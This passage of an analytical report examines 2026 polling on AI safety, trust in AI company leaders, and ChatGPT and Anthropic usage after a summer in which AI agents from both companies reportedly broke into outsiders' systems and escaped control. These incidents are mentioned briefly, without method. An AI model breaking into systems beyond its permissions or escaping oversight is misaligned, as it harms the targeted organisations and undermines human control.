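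The same poll asked whether it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%, about the same three-to-one majority that pollsters had found before the summer. Neither option mentioned slowing down. Reuters/Ipsos asked about that separately, and 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and nearly a third weren't sure or didn't answer. So at least 18% of the sample (73 − 55) put safety first without calling a slowdown good. Some of them may believe that companies can be safe at full speed, and others may not know what a slowdown would involve.

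Opinion of AI itself had worsened slightly at most. In September, 39% thought it was having a negative effect on society and 11% thought the effect was positive. The 39% was up from 36% in August and was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but a 3-point rise between two polls of this size could be due to chance.

In the CBS poll, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought that the US needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. The US could slow down and still stay ahead if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were long enough to give some of it up. Otherwise people would have to choose between safety and the lead, and the Reuters/Ipsos result suggests that most would choose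 safety, at least when the question doesn't name China.

AP-NORC has the best sample of the three because NORC recruits its panel by random selection. In its poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

There is no sign in these figures that the summer's events made many more people think AI was moving too fast. In YouGov's poll from around the start of June, before the break-ins, 74% of people with an opinion said it was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Different panels and wording could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that worry had fallen. But a large rise in worry should have been visible despite those differences. Perhaps people who already thought AI was moving too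 fast saw the break-ins as confirmation.

Views on the speed of AI development may have become more divided by party. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points, compared with 9 points on YouGov's similar question in May. Almost all the difference between the two polls is among Republicans. President Trump had spoken against slowing down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and some of his supporters may have followed him. However, CBS News reports that views in its own poll did not closely follow party or age.

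About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Only about half said this about technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People seem to worry as much about losing control of AI as about losing jobs, though respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

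They had little faith in the politicians who would have to act. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. People who distrust the companies' promises and doubt that the government will regulate them may conclude that nobody will deal with the problem. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving lorries to threaten his job, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control it.

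### How people read the pauses

People could see a pause as responsible, as self-interested, or as an admission that the technology is dangerous. No published poll seems to have asked Americans which of these they believed. Someone could also hold more than one of these views. For example, they could think OpenAI was right to stop and be more frightened because it had to.

The majority in favour of a slowdown suggests that many people would consider a pause responsible. On the day OpenAI announced its first pause, 55% of adults told Just Capital that slowing down would increase their trust in AI models. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that only 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders in November, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. If the actual pauses had raised trust as much as the Just Capital poll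 implied, some sign of it should have appeared by then. But Pew asked about tech leaders in general, most of whose companies had not paused training, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have gained some trust without affecting the result much.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from mid-November, is closer to the subject because it concerns "the leaders of major AI companies". But it groups those leaders together, so respondents could not rate one who had paused training differently from one who had not. The words "in general" also direct attention away from any particular decision.

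The polls give more evidence of fear than of new trust, but the pauses may not have caused the fear. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey already wanted limits on AI smarter than humans in June, before the public knew of any break-ins. Some people also doubt what the companies' employees tell them. A quarter of French respondents, for example, thought warnings of extinction were marketing.

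In mid-August, Amodei wrote on social media that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He thought that people had distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and he doubted that any publicity campaign could change their minds. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. He chose a visible benefit as his example rather than a safety promise, although he called for slower development four weeks later.

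Critics accuse AI companies of saying one thing and doing another. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem*, an opinion piece from November, argues that Amodei frightens people about AI while racing to sell it, and that this has made Americans distrust the industry. Its writer, who is openly pro-AI, asks why the companies keep building if the dangers are so grave. Anthropic usually answers that stopping would let less careful rivals take the lead, which a sceptic may find convenient.

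The piece is less persuasive about what caused the distrust. It cites Gallup's finding that few Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share was almost as low a year earlier, long before Amodei's essay. It also cites the 79% who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but people can worry about job losses without having heard of Amodei.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint on his blog, thezvi. He writes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus, because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. He also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. According to The Indian Express, the prospectus does disclose that the company had delayed training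 a powerful new model over security concerns. In late November, Anthropic also announced some modest delays that did not depend on what its rivals did.

The two critics may both be right, because Amodei warns television viewers of catastrophe while investors read a long legal document. But people who notice the difference in tone have reason to think Anthropic adjusts its warnings to suit its interests. Many people were already suspicious of the companies' motives when Verasight asked in June.

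### What users and subscribers did

OpenAI regularly publishes the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, so the months before and after the break-in can be compared. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists most of the announcements. The other figures in the table come from news reports, and the monthly gains are rough because OpenAI rounds its totals.

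| Date | ChatGPT's weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | – |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | about 25 million |
| End of July 2026 | about 1 billion | about 20 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million |
| 2 December 2026 | over 1.2 billion | probably under 50 million |

ChatGPT grew about five times as fast in the two months after the break-in became known as in the five months before. Until then OpenAI had been behind schedule, as it had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). Adam Fry, who leads work on the consumer version of ChatGPT, said that it went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI*). That fits the dates of two news reports. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than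 1 billion active users* (2026) carried the first announcement of a billion at the end of July, and *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, appeared on 29 September. IT之家 dates the first billion to the end of August, which would make the growth even faster.

The break-in probably attracted few of these people. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and students were returning to school and university in many countries. OpenAI also decides whom to count and when to announce a total, although it had no obvious reason to change its method during a scandal.

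Growth then seems to have slowed sharply. If ChatGPT had kept adding 100 million users a month, it would have had about 1.4 billion by 2 December, but OpenAI was still saying "more than 1.2 billion". The slowdown began just after the second pause and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so these events could have put some people off. The end of the back-to-school rush could explain the timing equally well, as could OpenAI repeating an old figure.

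American opinion can't have much influence on these totals. The United States has about 340 million people, so even if all of them used ChatGPT, more than 70% of its users would live elsewhere. New users in other countries would hide a modest American boycott. To detect one, researchers would need daily American figures like those Sensor Tower published during the Pentagon dispute.

The number of people paying for ChatGPT also rose. In February it had over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. By 2 December the combined total had passed 100 million, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is an increase of roughly 70%, and the share of weekly users who pay rose from about 6.6% to about 8.3%. OpenAI published no total between those dates, so most of the rise could have come before July. But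 if many subscribers left because of the break-in, OpenAI more than replaced them within a few months.

Use of OpenAI's dots would be a better test of whether the break-ins changed what people do. OpenAI introduced these personal agents, which run all the time and act without waiting for a request, at its developer conference in September, the month of the second pause. With the user's permission, a dot can sign in to websites and pay for things, though the user has to confirm each payment. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its $20 plan. Someone worried by the break-ins might keep asking ChatGPT for recipes but refuse to let a dot use their passwords. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many subscribers have turned dots on.

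The contrast with the Pentagon dispute, when Americans deleted ChatGPT at four times the usual rate on a single day, probably has several causes. In February one company had refused and another had accepted, so people could take sides by switching. In the summer, agents from both companies had broken into outsiders' systems and the heads of both were asking for restraint, so moving from ChatGPT to Claude would have made little sense as a protest. The victims were mostly other organisations, not people who used the chatbots. Neither political party had championed either company.

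Many people also use AI for work while wanting outside control over it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulating AI companies and deeply concerned about AI's effect on children.

### Anthropic's reputation after its own incidents

Anthropic had more to lose than OpenAI from a safety failure because it relies more on its reputation for care. The earliest survey that might have recorded any damage found that young adults distrusted Amodei even more than Altman. CNBC and Generation Lab questioned 1,088 people and published the survey in mid-August, two weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

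*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a survey that asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" People apparently had only two answers to choose from, since 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft and 65% did not, which adds up to 100%. That probably counted against Amodei, who is less famous than Altman or Musk. Fame can't be the only explanation, though, since Nadella is also less famous than those two and did better than both, perhaps because young people know Microsoft as an ordinary software company. A single survey can't show whether Amodei's rating had fallen since the break-ins.

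Co/efficient's May survey would be a useful baseline. Veleonis reports that voters' net opinion of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X/xAI was negative by 20 to 42 points. Anthropic was therefore already unpopular with voters before the break-ins, though it was less well known than the others. Neither co/efficient nor Veleonis seems to have repeated the survey. A brand tracker would be the best measure of Anthropic's standing after July, but no published readings run past the summer.

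Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that failing to manage the risks of AI could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks. The prospectus uses the recent break-ins to illustrate what can go wrong when AI acts with too much freedom, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

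These warnings are poor evidence that any customer had left. Companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list was unusual mainly for its content and its length. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it took up nearly a third of the 335-page document. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. Investors still bought the shares when Anthropic sold them in November.

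At the time, Anthropic reported about 40 million customers, without separating consumers from businesses. The outside estimates from June covered only consumers, so the new figure doesn't show whether Anthropic had gained or lost users over the summer.

Revenue offers a better comparison. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the same quarter as its disclosure, so lost trust could have contributed. But OpenAI's break-in was better known, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI. If customers had been punishing companies for letting agents escape, OpenAI should have suffered at least as much. Mowshowitz's explanation, that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical use, accounts for the difference between the two companies.
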